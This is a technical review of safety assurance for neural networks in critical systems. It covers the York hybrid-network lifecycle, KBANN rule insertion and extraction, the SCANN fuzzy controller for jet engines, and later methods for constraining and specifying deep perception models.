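Kurd and Kelly published their lifecycle for hybrid networks in 2003 and described it again with Austin in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*. Suppose an expert knows that a chemical plant should trip (shut down automatically) if the pressure is high and the relief valve is not open. Developers insert this rule into a network, train the network on data, and then extract the rules it now follows.

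Shavlik's *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (1992) had already divided work on hybrid networks into these stages of insertion, refinement and extraction. Kurd and Kelly added hazard analysis and a second round of learning that could continue in service.

### The first half of the W

Kurd and Kelly's diagram goes down and up twice, forming a W instead of the V used for ordinary software. The top level is the symbolic level, where people read and write rules. The bottom level is the neural learning level, where training changes the weights. Algorithms at the translation level in between turn rules into networks on the way down and networks into rules on the way up.

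The requirements are deliberately incomplete. For the plant, the only requirements might be that it must shut down before the vessel can burst and should avoid needless shutdowns. Domain experts then write everything they know about the problem as logical rules.

At this point, analysts carry out preliminary hazard identification. They treat the system as a black box and use the experts' knowledge and past data to list the ways it could cause harm, such as failing to trip in time. In functional hazard analysis, they then examine how each rule could lead to one of those hazards. This identifies the most critical rules, the areas that need extra training data, and any missing rules. In the example, an analyst might notice that a valve can be open but blocked, and add a rule to trip at extreme pressure whatever the valve's position. The corrected rules are then ready for insertion.

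### Turning a rule into a network

One of the York designs used the knowledge-based artificial neural network, or KBANN. Towell and Shavlik explained how to build one in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994). Facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units and final conclusions become output units. A condition that must be true for a conclusion gets a weight of +4, and one that must be false gets −4. The conclusion's unit subtracts a threshold of (P − ½) × 4, where P is the number of conditions that must be true.

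The trip rule has one condition that must be true (the pressure is high) and one that must be false (the valve is open), so its threshold is 2. If each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the unit's output is

1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = 4 × pressure − 4 × valve − 2.

The system trips when the output is above 0.5. The last column of the table shows what happens if training changes the valve weight from −4 to −1:

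| Pressure high? | Valve open? | Original output | Output with valve weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| No | No | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The changed unit trips whenever the pressure is high, even if the valve is open, so it no longer follows the rule.

Suppose the plant should also trip if the temperature is high and the coolant is low. One unit cannot represent both rules. The weights for high pressure and a closed valve would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would those for high temperature and low coolant, so all four weights would add up to more than twice the threshold. If we instead pair high pressure with high temperature, and a closed valve with low coolant, at least one of these pairs must also exceed the threshold, and it would trip the plant when neither rule applied. Towell and Shavlik therefore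 gave each rule its own hidden unit and connected these to an output unit that becomes active if any of them does.

Developers can also allow for gaps in the experts' knowledge by adding extra hidden units and inputs that do not appear in the rules. The algorithm then connects every unit to all those in the next layer, giving the new links weights close to zero. Training can strengthen these links if the data support them.

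Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems in DNA analysis, one of which was to recognise promoters, short sequences that come before genes. The rules from the biological literature recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data, but a network that started from these rules and then learned from examples generalised better than the other methods they tried. Its advantage over ordinary training was largest when there were few examples. This is encouraging for safety work, where examples of dangerous conditions are usually scarce. However, training can also spoil a good rule when the data are unrepresentative.

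### Dynamic learning and review

The first round of training is called dynamic learning because it can change the network's structure, for example by adding hidden units for new rules. Between passes through the training data, analysts carry out the preliminary system safety assessment by extracting the current rules and looking for hazards in them. If they find any, they can edit the rules by hand or prepare new training data to steer the network. They repeat this until the network performs well enough.

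In the plant, the valve weight might rise to −1 because the training data include many incidents in which the valve was open but blocked. The extracted rule would then be "trip if the pressure is high". Analysts would see this change in the rule, which an average error rate would not show, and would have to decide whether the original rule had a real weakness or the data merely contained too many blocked-valve incidents.

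After dynamic learning, developers extract the refined rules, which experts can modify before reinserting them. At this stage, analysts carry out the second functional hazard analysis, examining how further learning might alter each rule. For a KBANN, they consider what would happen if learning added, removed or inverted a condition. Removing "the valve is not open" from the trip rule would cause needless shutdowns. Adding "the temperature is high" would be more dangerous, because the plant would keep running at high pressure if its temperature was normal. Analysts list the permitted changes, and developers turn them into limits on the weights.

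### Limits for static learning

In the second round, static learning, the structure is fixed and the weights can change only within these limits. To find the limit for the valve weight v, take the case where the pressure is high and the valve is open. The unit must not trip, so the weighted sum must stay below zero:

4 + v − 2 < 0, which gives v < −2.

This holds only if the other values do not change. By the same reasoning, the pressure weight p must stay between 2 and 6 if the valve weight is −4 and the threshold is 2. But if p rises to 5.5 and v rises to −2.5, each is within its own limit and the unit still breaks the rule, because 5.5 − 2.5 − 2 = 1. If all three values can change, the conditions for a threshold b are

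b > 0, p > b and p + v < b.

One safe choice is to fix the threshold at 2, keep p between 3 and 5, and keep v below −3.5. Then p + v is always less than 1.5.

The limits must also cover the links whose weights started near zero. If ten other inputs are active and each has reached a weight of 0.25, they add 2.5 to the sum, which is enough to trip the original unit with the valve open.

Towell and Shavlik described a gentler way to preserve rules, which adds a penalty to the training error for each weight that moves. The penalty for moving a weight a distance d is proportional to d²/(1 + d²). Moving the valve weight from −4 to −1 adds a penalty of 0.9 units, and the penalty stays below 1 unit however far the weight moves, so enough contrary data can overcome it. They did not use this penalty in their reported experiments. In one of their networks, however, they froze the weights and thresholds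 of certain units that represented definitions, which is a stricter version of York's limits.

Because the limits still apply after deployment, Kurd, Kelly and Austin thought that static learning could continue in service. Engineers could extract the rules at any time to update their knowledge or see how conditions had changed. For example, a valve weight drifting towards its limit might mean that valves were getting blocked more often. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005), Kurd and Kelly applied the lifecycle to a jet engine, using a network of fuzzy rules designed for the purpose.

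### Do the rules describe the network?

The York safety argument depends on the rules accurately describing the network. They can fail to do so even before training. Suppose five rules like the trip rule each have a hidden unit, and the output unit should trip the plant if any of them applies. If every rule is one condition short of applying, each hidden unit outputs 0.12 instead of 0. With weights of 4, they contribute about 2.4 in total, which exceeds the output unit's threshold of 2. The plant trips although no rule applies, which an analyst who read only the rules would not expect.

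Doubling all the weights and thresholds solves the problem in this example, because each hidden unit then outputs only 0.02. But it also makes the units more confident, and Towell and Shavlik found that networks which start with confident answers are hard to correct by standard training. They used a different error function to reduce this difficulty.

Extraction is harder than insertion. The obvious method is to find every minimal set of inputs that activates a unit and write each set as an "and" rule. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs, each with a weight of 4, and a threshold of 42. Any 11 active inputs total 44, but 10 total only 40, so the method produces one rule for each of the 167,960 ways to choose 11 inputs from 20. That is too many for a person to review, even though the single rule "at least 11 of these 20" describes the unit completely.

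Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, introduced an algorithm that looks for such "M-of-N" rules directly. It groups links with similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, and removes groups that make no difference. It then retrains only the thresholds and writes out the rules. In their example, a unit has a threshold of 11, four links with weights of about 1.1, and three with weights of about 6.1. Any two strong inputs can activate the unit, but one strong input cannot, even with all four weak ones (6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5). The algorithm therefore removes the weak links, and the rule becomes "at least 2 of these 3".

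Searching for M-of-N rules by brute force would also be impractical. *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* calculates that a unit with 20 inputs has over 46 billion possible rules of this kind, and uses the unit's weights to narrow the search.

On the training examples, Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for their other DNA problem. But when the network was wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% and 31% of the time. The network was rarely wrong, but its errors are what a hazard analyst most needs to see. Promoter recognition has only two possible answers, so whenever the rules differed from a wrong answer, they were right. An analyst reading the rules would get too favourable an impression of the network.

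The York lifecycle reduces this problem if developers use the reviewed rules to build a new network for static learning, instead of continuing with the old weights. The new network then starts close to the rules the analysts approved, but it loses anything the old network had learned that those rules did not capture. Rules extracted later, while the network is in service, can still be misleading.

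The names of the units can be misleading too. The extraction method assumes that a hidden unit keeps its original meaning during training. Towell and Shavlik found that this was usually true in their networks, but acknowledged evidence that it may not be in general. If a unit labelled "pressure is high" learned to respond partly to vibration, the extracted trip rule would not show the change.

An analyst could try to prove that an extracted rule holds for every input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, showed that this problem is co-NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but every known method for ruling out counterexamples can take exponentially longer as the network grows. The result covers both M-of-N rules and simpler ones, but it concerns the worst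 case, so proofs may still be practical for networks that are small or whose weights are limited to make the proof easy.

Wurm also considered whether a set of rules is consistent and whether it determines an output for every input. For example, "trip if the pressure is high and the valve is not open" conflicts with "never trip during start-up" if the pressure is high and the valve is not open during start-up. Checking for such conflicts is at least as hard as checking a single rule.

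### Inputs without expert rules

The trip rule is easy to analyse because "pressure" and "valve" have clear meanings, unlike the individual pixels of a road scene. Kurd, Kelly and Austin recognised that if-then rules would not suit every application. They suggested replacing the rules with other functions familiar to specialists in the field, such as image filters, and thought the lifecycle would not need to change.

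They took this idea from van der Zwaag, Slump and Spaanenburg (2002), who argued in *Analysis of Neural Networks in Terms of Domain Functions* that most networks have too many inputs for an extracted rule set to be readable. Van der Zwaag and colleagues proposed describing control networks in terms of basic control operations, and image networks in terms of differential operators, which measure how brightness changes across an image. In their case study, networks had learned to detect edges using windows of 5 × 5 pixels. They treated a hidden unit's 25 weights as a filter and calculated which operators it combined and in which directions these worked best, so that they could compare the unit directly with standard edge detectors.

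Such a description can show that a unit detects vertical edges, but functional hazard analysis also requires knowing what happens if the unit misses one. A wrong valve signal in the plant leads directly to a wrong decision about tripping, whereas one missed edge in a pedestrian detector may make no difference, or may matter only in combination with thousands of other signals. Image filters could therefore replace rules as a description of parts of a network, but they do not show how each part is linked to a hazard, and the York lifecycle depends on that link. Van der Zwaag and colleagues also suggested using what people learn from the network to build a conventional system and putting that into service, which avoids some of this difficulty.

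### Extracting rules from recent networks

Rule extraction is still most successful on small networks whose inputs have names. *Bern2Edge* (2026) reports a rule set that agreed with its network 91.8% of the time on a dataset with ten inputs, close to Towell and Shavlik's 93% on a different task. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), the best rules were 94% accurate and the network they came from was 96.3% accurate, so the rules made 60 errors in every 1,000 cases, compared with the network's 37.

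*NeuroRule* (2026) reports that rules extracted from networks trained on clinical data were usually slightly less accurate than the networks on familiar kinds of data, but more accurate on unfamiliar kinds. This would be a reason to deploy the rules instead of the network. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) instead uses networks in which each unit can correspond exactly to a logical formula. If every unit meets the condition for this, the network and the formula are the same function, and if not, the method gives a limit on the difference between them.

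Rule extraction from deep networks is much less complete. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) applied the M-of-N approach one layer at a time to convolutional networks, which scan images with small learned filters. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), most methods that extract and combine rules layer by layer do not scale to modern networks. It uses a different method to extract rules from a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative. That network is a transformer, the type behind large language models.

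*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that transformers that process images are especially difficult to interpret because they spread information across the whole network. It describes NeSyViT, a method that replaces the network's last layer with one trained to produce a small number of yes-or-no concepts. A separate program then finds logical rules that connect the concepts to the answer. An analyst could review these rules much as Kurd and Kelly intended, but the rules do not cover how the network gets from pixels to concepts, so a correct rule about legs will not help if the network does not recognise a pedestrian's legs.

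*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) found that fairly simple rules could approximate some features in one language model's attention layers, which combine information from different words. Other features were hard to describe with concise rules.

Some researchers have tried to learn rules from images without an expert. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a model that handles both images and text proposes rules from a few labelled pictures of Sudoku grids, and a second network tests them. The system recovered the correct rules for several styles of handwritten characters. But Sudoku's rules are short, exact and widely published, whereas nobody has an exact rule for recognising a pedestrian.

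Compact rules remain practical where people have already named the relevant features. *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (2026) uses 19 rules about 14 types of defect to help grade damaged pipes. The rules stay fixed in use, but the developers extracted them from a decision tree rather than a neural network.

### Building rules into recent networks

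Researchers have made more progress inserting rules than extracting them. Many methods add a penalty to the training error whenever a network breaks a rule. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) points out that this encourages the network to follow the rule but does not guarantee it. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) contrasts these penalties with methods that each make violations impossible for a particular class of constraints.

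One such method is CCN+, a final layer that corrects a network's outputs to satisfy logical rules. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes how the layer orders the rules, then adjusts the outputs one at a time. For example, if a rule says that every cyclist is a road user, and the network reports a cyclist but no road user, the layer changes the second output to report a road user. If the network has mistaken a signpost for a cyclist, both outputs then satisfy the rule but are wrong.

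For numerical outputs, *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds linear limits, which can depend on the input, into feedforward networks and transformers, and proves that the outputs obey them for every input. In the earlier insulin example, a limit that depends on the glucose reading could work where a fixed range of doses failed, if clinicians can specify it and the reading is correct. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of enforcement to nonlinear limits. It adjusts the output repeatedly and, under certain mathematical conditions, can bring it as close to meeting the limits as the developer requires.

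These methods achieve part of what Kurd and Kelly wanted from static learning. The guarantee comes from how the final layer works, so further training cannot remove it as long as the layer and its limits stay in place. It also covers the output of the whole network, whereas a limit on the valve weight protects only one unit. But it applies only to the rules people have written and does not make the rest of the network readable.

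A network can even satisfy all its rules while misapplying the terms in them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a network classifies two valves in photographs as open or closed, and a built-in rule trips the plant if exactly one is open. The training data show only whether the plant should trip. If the network mistakes every open valve for a closed one and vice versa, the trip decision is still always right, because exactly one valve is open whenever exactly one is closed. Testing the trip decision would never reveal the mistake, but an operator who relied on the network to check that a valve was closed would be wrong every time.

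## The constrained fuzzy network and its jet engine trial

Rules with yes-or-no conclusions suit a plant that either trips or keeps running, but a jet engine controller has to choose an amount of fuel, and the right amount varies smoothly with the thrust the pilot demands. Between 2004 and 2007 the York researchers developed a second hybrid network for problems of this kind, the "safety critical artificial neural network", or SCANN. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, wanted it to keep learning in highly critical roles while still allowing an analytical safety argument. They started from the fuzzy self-organising map, which Petri Vuorimaa had published in 1994, and added constraints from hazard analysis.

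### Fuzzy rules and their average

An ordinary self-organising map is a grid of units, each with a position in the space of possible inputs. For every training example, the algorithm moves the nearest unit and its neighbours on the grid a little towards the example, so the units gather where the data are. Vuorimaa replaced the units with fuzzy rules. Training first positions the rules and then fine-tunes them.

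A fuzzy rule can apply partly. Take the rule "if the demand is medium, set the fuel flow to 40%", with demand on a scale from 0 to 100. "Medium" is a fuzzy set, which means that each demand belongs to it to some degree between 0 and 1. Suppose this membership is 1 at a demand of 50 and falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance of 40 on either side. A demand of 60 then has a membership of 0.75. When a rule has several conditions, designers usually multiply the memberships or take the smallest. The result is the rule's firing strength. Here are three rules for a demand of 60:

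| Demand is | Peak of the fuzzy set | Fuel flow | Firing strength at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| Medium | 50 | 40% | 0.75 |
| High | 80 | 60% | 0.5 |

The network's output y is the average of the rules' outputs c₁, c₂ and so on, weighted by their firing strengths w₁, w₂ and so on:

y = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For a demand of 60 this gives (0.75 × 40 + 0.5 × 60) / 1.25, or 48%.

### Why the output stays in range

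Dividing each firing strength by the total gives each rule a share. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the rule outputs cᵢ and cannot be below the smallest or above the largest. As long as at least one rule fires, the three rules can therefore produce only fuel flows between 20% and 60%, however training changes the fuzzy sets.

A rule that does not fire has a share of zero, so the limit on the output is tighter for particular inputs. At a demand of 60, only "medium" and "high" fire, so the output must be between 40% and 60%. An engineer can see this from the rules without running the network.

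A standard radial basis function network lacks this property because it adds the weighted outputs without dividing by the total weight. With the same numbers, it would give 62.5% at a demand of 65, which is higher than any rule's output, and 10% at a demand of 0, which is lower than any rule's output.

Dividing by the total firing strength also hides the warning that Paven valued in radial basis function networks, whose hidden units all have outputs near zero when an input is unfamiliar. Suppose the fuzzy sets are bell curves of width 20 instead of triangles, and a faulty sensor reports a demand of 150. The total firing strength is only about 0.002, but nearly all of it belongs to "high", so the average is an ordinary 60%. The system can still detect the unfamiliar input if it checks the total before dividing.

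### What the constraints have to add

A fuel flow can be within the overall range and still be dangerous at a particular moment. In a later paper with researchers at Oxford, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, named several failure modes that an adaptive controller must avoid under all conditions. They include omission (no output when there should be one), commission (an output where there should not be one) and sudden jumps. The three-rule example needs a different constraint for each failure:

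| Constraint | Failure mode it addresses |
|---|---|
| At least one rule fires for every valid input | Omission |
| Each rule's output stays between set limits | Output too high or too low |
| Each fuzzy set stays near its original position | Commission, such as high fuel at low demand |
| Neighbouring fuzzy sets overlap enough | Sudden jumps |

Coverage fails if training makes the fuzzy sets too narrow. If each set reached only 12 on either side of its peak, no rule would fire at a demand of 65, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

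Training can also change the rules' outputs, which is why limits on them matter. Suppose learning may move the "medium" output between 35% and 45% and the "high" output between 55% and 60%, while the fuzzy sets stay fixed. At a demand of 60, the two rules have shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The lowest possible fuel flow is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 55 = 43%, and the highest is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 60 = 51%. If hazard analysis shows that the engine becomes unstable above 55% at that demand, the limits leave a margin of four percentage points.

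These figures depend on where the fuzzy sets are. If training moved the peak of "high" from 80 to 20, a demand of 10 would produce 40% fuel, twice the intended 20%, even though every rule output would be unchanged and the fuel would stay within the overall range.

The overlap between neighbouring sets controls how steeply the output can change. In the original example, the fuel flow rises by 0.4 percentage points for each extra point of demand between 60 and 80. If each set extended only 16 points either side of its peak, the fuel flow would stay at 40% up to a demand of 64, then rise to 60% at 66. This steep rise would occur even though there was no gap between neighbouring sets and the output stayed within its range.

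### The gas turbine study

Nabney and Cressy (1996), in *Neural network control of a gas turbine*, had already used several neural controllers on a simulated airliner engine, both to govern thrust and to keep the engine's variables in safe operating regions. The Aston assessment guidelines did not cover neural controllers, so Nabney's own group did not yet know how to assess this application.

Kurd and Kelly studied the same kind of engine in 2005. Air enters a jet engine through compressors, mixes with burning fuel, and drives a turbine on its way out. Control systems set the fuel flow, the angle of the vanes that guide air into the high-pressure compressor, and the area of the exhaust nozzle. A major hazard is surge, a violent pulsation of the airflow that can cut thrust or destroy the engine. It is a particular concern when the pilot demands high thrust. Engineers plot a surge line, which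 marks where the airflow becomes unstable at each engine speed, and a working line some distance from it, which the engine must not cross.

Kurd and colleagues reported that earlier researchers had used fuzzy rules to control an engine's fuel, vanes and nozzle, and that these rules performed better than schedules made from linear or polynomial formulas. SCANN added safe adaptation. Engines wear between services, so a fixed schedule has to compromise between new and worn engines. A controller that adjusts to the engine's condition can avoid some of that compromise, and Kurd and Kelly expected it to be cheaper to run.

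They worked through the York lifecycle for this engine, showing where each safety analysis fitted into development. For the chemical plant's trip rule, the second functional hazard analysis examines what would happen if learning added or inverted a condition. For fuzzy rules, analysts use it to set fixed limits on how far learning may change each number in a rule. The network can then adapt in service within these limits without anyone repeating the analysis after every change.

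The trial was a simulation in which Kurd and Kelly connected SCANN to a computer model of a gas turbine. They used their own simulation tool to illustrate the network's benefits and safety. The trial is reasonable evidence that the network could do the job and that the lifecycle was workable. It adds little to the case that the output stays within its limits, because that follows from the arithmetic. It is harder to establish whether the limits are right for a real engine, and a simulation can help with that only as well as its model represents the engine.

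### When the engine changes more than expected

The limits are fixed before the engine enters service. Kurd and colleagues came to regard this as a serious weakness, acknowledging that unexpected conditions could immediately invalidate the limits and leave no safety assurance. In the three-rule example, the limits allow up to 51% fuel at a demand of 60, which is safe if instability begins at 55%. If sudden blade damage lowered that point to 49%, the network could satisfy every constraint and still cause a surge.

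The limits can also be too strict in an emergency. The group's example was a pilot who needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision:

| Safety objective | Normal flight | Avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum surge margin, both compressors | 6.6% | 1% |
| Maximum turbine blade temperature | 813°C | 1,730°C |

The second set of figures would put the engine at unnecessary risk in normal flight, but in the emergency the first set could prevent the controller from finding the thrust needed to save the aircraft.

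Kurd and colleagues therefore proposed a system that would revise the limits in flight. Software would rank the current dangers and use the ranking to set a "safety policy", such as reducing surge margin to gain thrust. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the best, would search for new fuzzy rules for all the controllers at once. It would start from a library of solutions to situations that engineers had foreseen. An engine model would predict the effects of each candidate, and the system would reject those with unacceptable risks. Smoothing functions would then phase in the new rules, because an abrupt switch could damage the hardware.

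This would solve the problem of outdated limits but give up much of what made SCANN attractive. Engineers could no longer read the permitted outputs from limits they had approved in advance. Safety would depend on accurate sensors, a search that finishes in time and an engine model that stays accurate while the engine is breaking down. Kurd and colleagues recognised these difficulties and wrote that much work remained. They again worked on a computer, using a model of a Rolls-Royce engine that could simulate wear and actuator faults to illustrate how the system might accept or reject candidates.

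SCANN does not appear to have controlled a real engine since. In *The Integration of Explanation-Based Learning and Fuzzy Control*, a thesis with BAE Systems as industrial partner, Timperley (2015) discussed York's hybrid networks as an approach to certification, but found that aviation guidelines did not allow a flight controller to change its responses after deployment. Engineers who wanted some adaptation used gain scheduling, in which they calculated the controller's settings in advance for each operating condition and stored them in look-up tables. In Timperley's own design, a ground station would do the learning and generate the fuzzy rules, and the aircraft would only execute them.

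### What SCANN gave up

In its simplest form, SCANN is close to a look-up table, and much of its transparency comes from this resemblance. If each fuzzy set in the example reached exactly 30 either side of its peak, the network would give 20%, 40% and 60% at the three peaks and interpolate linearly between them. Existing engine systems filled the gaps in their tables the same way, and Aston and SAGEM had hoped to replace this method with a smooth surface.

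With the wider sets of the original example, the output at a demand of 20 is 24% instead of 20%, because "medium" still fires slightly. Narrower sets would remove this error but make the output steeper. The limits on learning can also reduce accuracy. If a badly worn engine needed 63% fuel to deliver the thrust demanded, the network could not supply it, however much data supported that value. These limits may be the right choice for safety, but they restrict adaptation most in engines that have changed a lot.

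The number of inputs is a more serious restriction. With three fuzzy sets for each input, covering every combination takes 3 rules for one input, 243 for five and 59,049 for ten, and an engineer would have to justify limits for each rule. A self-organising map needs fewer rules because it places them only where there are data, but someone then has to show that no valid input falls into a gap. Kurd and colleagues conceded that safety engineers could not practically work out such limits for controllers with multiple inputs. They added that the controllers on an engine affect one another, so engineers cannot set limits for each one separately. These limitations therefore apply to the intended application, a real engine.

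Even valid limits do not guarantee stable control. A controller that alternated the fuel flow between 43% and 51% would satisfy the limits at a demand of 60 but make the engine oscillate. Ruling this out requires analysing the controller and the engine together.

### Limits on deep networks

*Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) distinguishes between taking a network out of the safety-critical path and making the network itself fit for that path. SCANN attempted the second, while current advice in aviation leans towards the first. *Can machine learning systems be certified on aircraft*, from the engineering consultancy Beca, recommends using conventional software to restrict an AI component's authority, for instance by limiting how far an autopilot may roll the aircraft. Like IEC 61508's safety bag, such a limit works the same way however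 complex the network is.

SCANN's overall range is also easy to build into a deep network. The final layer can use softmax to divide a total of 1 between fixed values. If the values are 20%, 40% and 60%, and the shares are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the output is 44%. No input can push the output outside the range, and there is no coverage problem because softmax shares always add up to 1. But while the share for 60% in SCANN depends on how close the demand is to "high", in the deep network it depends on all the earlier layers, which could assign 60% fuel to a low demand. The deep network therefore keeps the guarantee for the whole range but loses the tighter, more useful guarantee for each input.

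The attention layers in transformers also compute weighted averages, with shares that add up to 1. This does not limit what a transformer can output, because the values being averaged change with the input and later layers transform the result.

Methods such as CAffNet and HardNet++ can restore output limits that vary with the input. Engineers could require a fuel flow between 43% and 51% at a demand of 60, and set different limits at other demands. The network can also take many more inputs than a readable set of fuzzy rules could. This is an advance on SCANN because nobody has to justify every rule. But someone still has to know which outputs are safe for each combination of inputs, which York found impractical for engines.

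Sudden jumps are harder to prevent in a deep network. Engineers can limit how much each layer amplifies changes in its input, and multiplying these limits gives a bound for the whole network. Ten layers that each amplify changes by at most 1.5 times have a combined bound of about 58 times, which may be far too loose to be useful. Limiting every layer to 1 guarantees that the output changes no more than the input does, but the network may then be unable to fit steep functions. The fuzzy sets involve the same conflict between accuracy and gradual change.

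Learning in service, SCANN's central aim, has made the least progress in aviation. Beca advises against retraining after certification, and Brown (2025), in *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms*, expects approval of any machine learning function in an aircraft to be "a formidable task". Enforced output limits would still apply after retraining, but the retrained network could change its fuel flow at a demand of 60 from 44% to 50%. If the original safety tests covered only 44%, engineers would have to test the engine again.

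## Specification, training data and unfamiliar inputs in deep networks

An engineer could follow how SCANN reached its outputs because it had few inputs, each with a plain meaning. Deep networks are mostly used for tasks without such inputs, like finding people in camera images, so they are a harder test of the early researchers' beliefs. This section covers three of those beliefs: that nobody can write a complete functional specification before development, that training data are part of the program but hard to check, and that a network is unreliable where its training data are sparse.

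### Specifying a pedestrian detector

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a simple automatic braking system as its example. A trained model detects pedestrians in the sensor data, and conventional code brakes when one is within a set distance. Engineers can specify the braking code completely and calculate that distance before collecting any images. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres during a half-second delay and another 14 metres while braking at 7 m/s², so the system must detect anyone in the car's path from at least 21 metres away.

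They can also work out how many mistakes the rest of the system can tolerate. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car has stopped ahead. The tracking software loses it after the detector misses it in 9 consecutive frames, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. The detector must therefore never miss the car in 14 consecutive frames.

A detector's average miss rate is a poor guide to whether it meets this requirement. If a detector missed stopped cars in 20% of frames, and the misses were independent, the chance that it would miss all of any given 14 frames would be about 1 in 6 billion. But consecutive frames look alike, so misses cluster. If one car in 1,000 has a shape or colour that the detector never recognises, the chance of missing a stopped car in all 14 frames is at least 1 in 1,000.

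Even the word "miss" needs a definition. Detectors draw a box around each person, and researchers often count the person as detected if the overlap between that box and the correct one is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size passes if it is off to one side by up to a third of its width, or about 20 cm for a person 60 cm wide. This rule is easy to apply, but whether a 20 cm error matters depends on where the person is standing.

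Nobody can write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian. *From Failure to Alignment* lists size, clothing, lighting and weather among the variations that can make the system fail. Engineers could add people in wheelchairs, people in costumes and people half hidden by a van, but the list would never be complete. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a fatal crash in which self-driving software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and kept changing its prediction of where the pedestrian would go. A requirement to avoid every solid object would make the labels less important, but the software would still have to detect the object and predict its path.

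Engineers have found partial substitutes for the missing definition, including human vision. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes earlier work that based reliability requirements on image changes that do not affect how well people see. If people can still recognise a pedestrian in a slightly blurred picture, the network should too. A tester can check this without defining "pedestrian", but only for the kinds of change that somebody thought to include.

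Another substitute is a limit on the error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) addresses the lack of any error specification for learned perception models by bounding their errors with a "perception contract". Suppose measurements show that when a network estimates 30 metres to the car ahead, the true distance is between 26 and 33 metres. The system can then pass 26 to the controller, which will be safe if it would have been safe with perfect information. But rain and fog make the errors larger, so bounds measured in clear weather may not hold, and a bound on distance doesn't help if the network fails to detect the car at all.

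Developers can also specify the conditions in which the system may operate, known as its operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the limits of this with a traffic sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. Specifying the domain addresses only the Chinese sign, and Hodge and colleagues warn that even this specification may be incomplete, because developers may not fully know the environment when they design the system.

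The early diagnosis therefore holds for perception itself, because nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, before or after development. Developers can precisely state stopping distances, how many misses in a row are tolerable, and operating conditions. These requirements connect the network to a hazard, but developers cannot derive the correct output for each image from them.

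### Training data as part of the program

When there is no written definition of a pedestrian, the labelled images have to serve as the specification. The Aston group's view that data are part of the "program" is now common in the car industry. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Qualcomm describe a shift towards treating data as safety-critical, equivalent to software code. Their framework, which follows the automotive guidelines ISO/PAS 8800, gives a dataset its own lifecycle, hazard analysis and requirements, and links each safety requirement to a measurable property of the data. For example, a requirement might set a minimum number of distinct traffic lights, or the share of recordings made at night. They add that research has not sufficiently explored how to turn such properties into verifiable evidence.

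Collecting more data does not remove the difficulty. They report that Tesla had gathered over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would have occurred about 90 times. But companies improve their datasets largely by finding wrong predictions in service, relabelling them and retraining. If the car drives past a pedestrian whom neither the software nor the driver noticed, nothing may prompt anyone to look at the recording.

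The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants datasets to be complete, meaning that they cover the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative, meaning that conditions occur in the expected proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that EASA's guidance does not specify how to quantify either property. They developed a method for measuring representativeness at the German Aerospace Center and demonstrated it on simulated near-collisions between aircraft.

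Their method begins with a target distribution for each operating parameter. Developers take this from real-world data if they have any. Otherwise they use, in order of preference, a reference simulation, a physically reasonable assumption or expert knowledge. They then measure how far the dataset departs from the target.

The chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance mentions, is a standard way to check whether a dataset has the expected proportion of each category. It adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all categories and rejects the dataset if the total is too large. Stefani and colleagues found it unsuitable for large datasets. Suppose half the images should show night scenes and 50.5% do. With 1,000 images the total is 0.1, below the usual rejection limit of 3.84. With 100,000 images it is 10, so the larger dataset is rejected for the same trivial mismatch. Cramér's V, one of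 the measures they adopted instead, removes the effect of dataset size and gives 0.01 in both cases.

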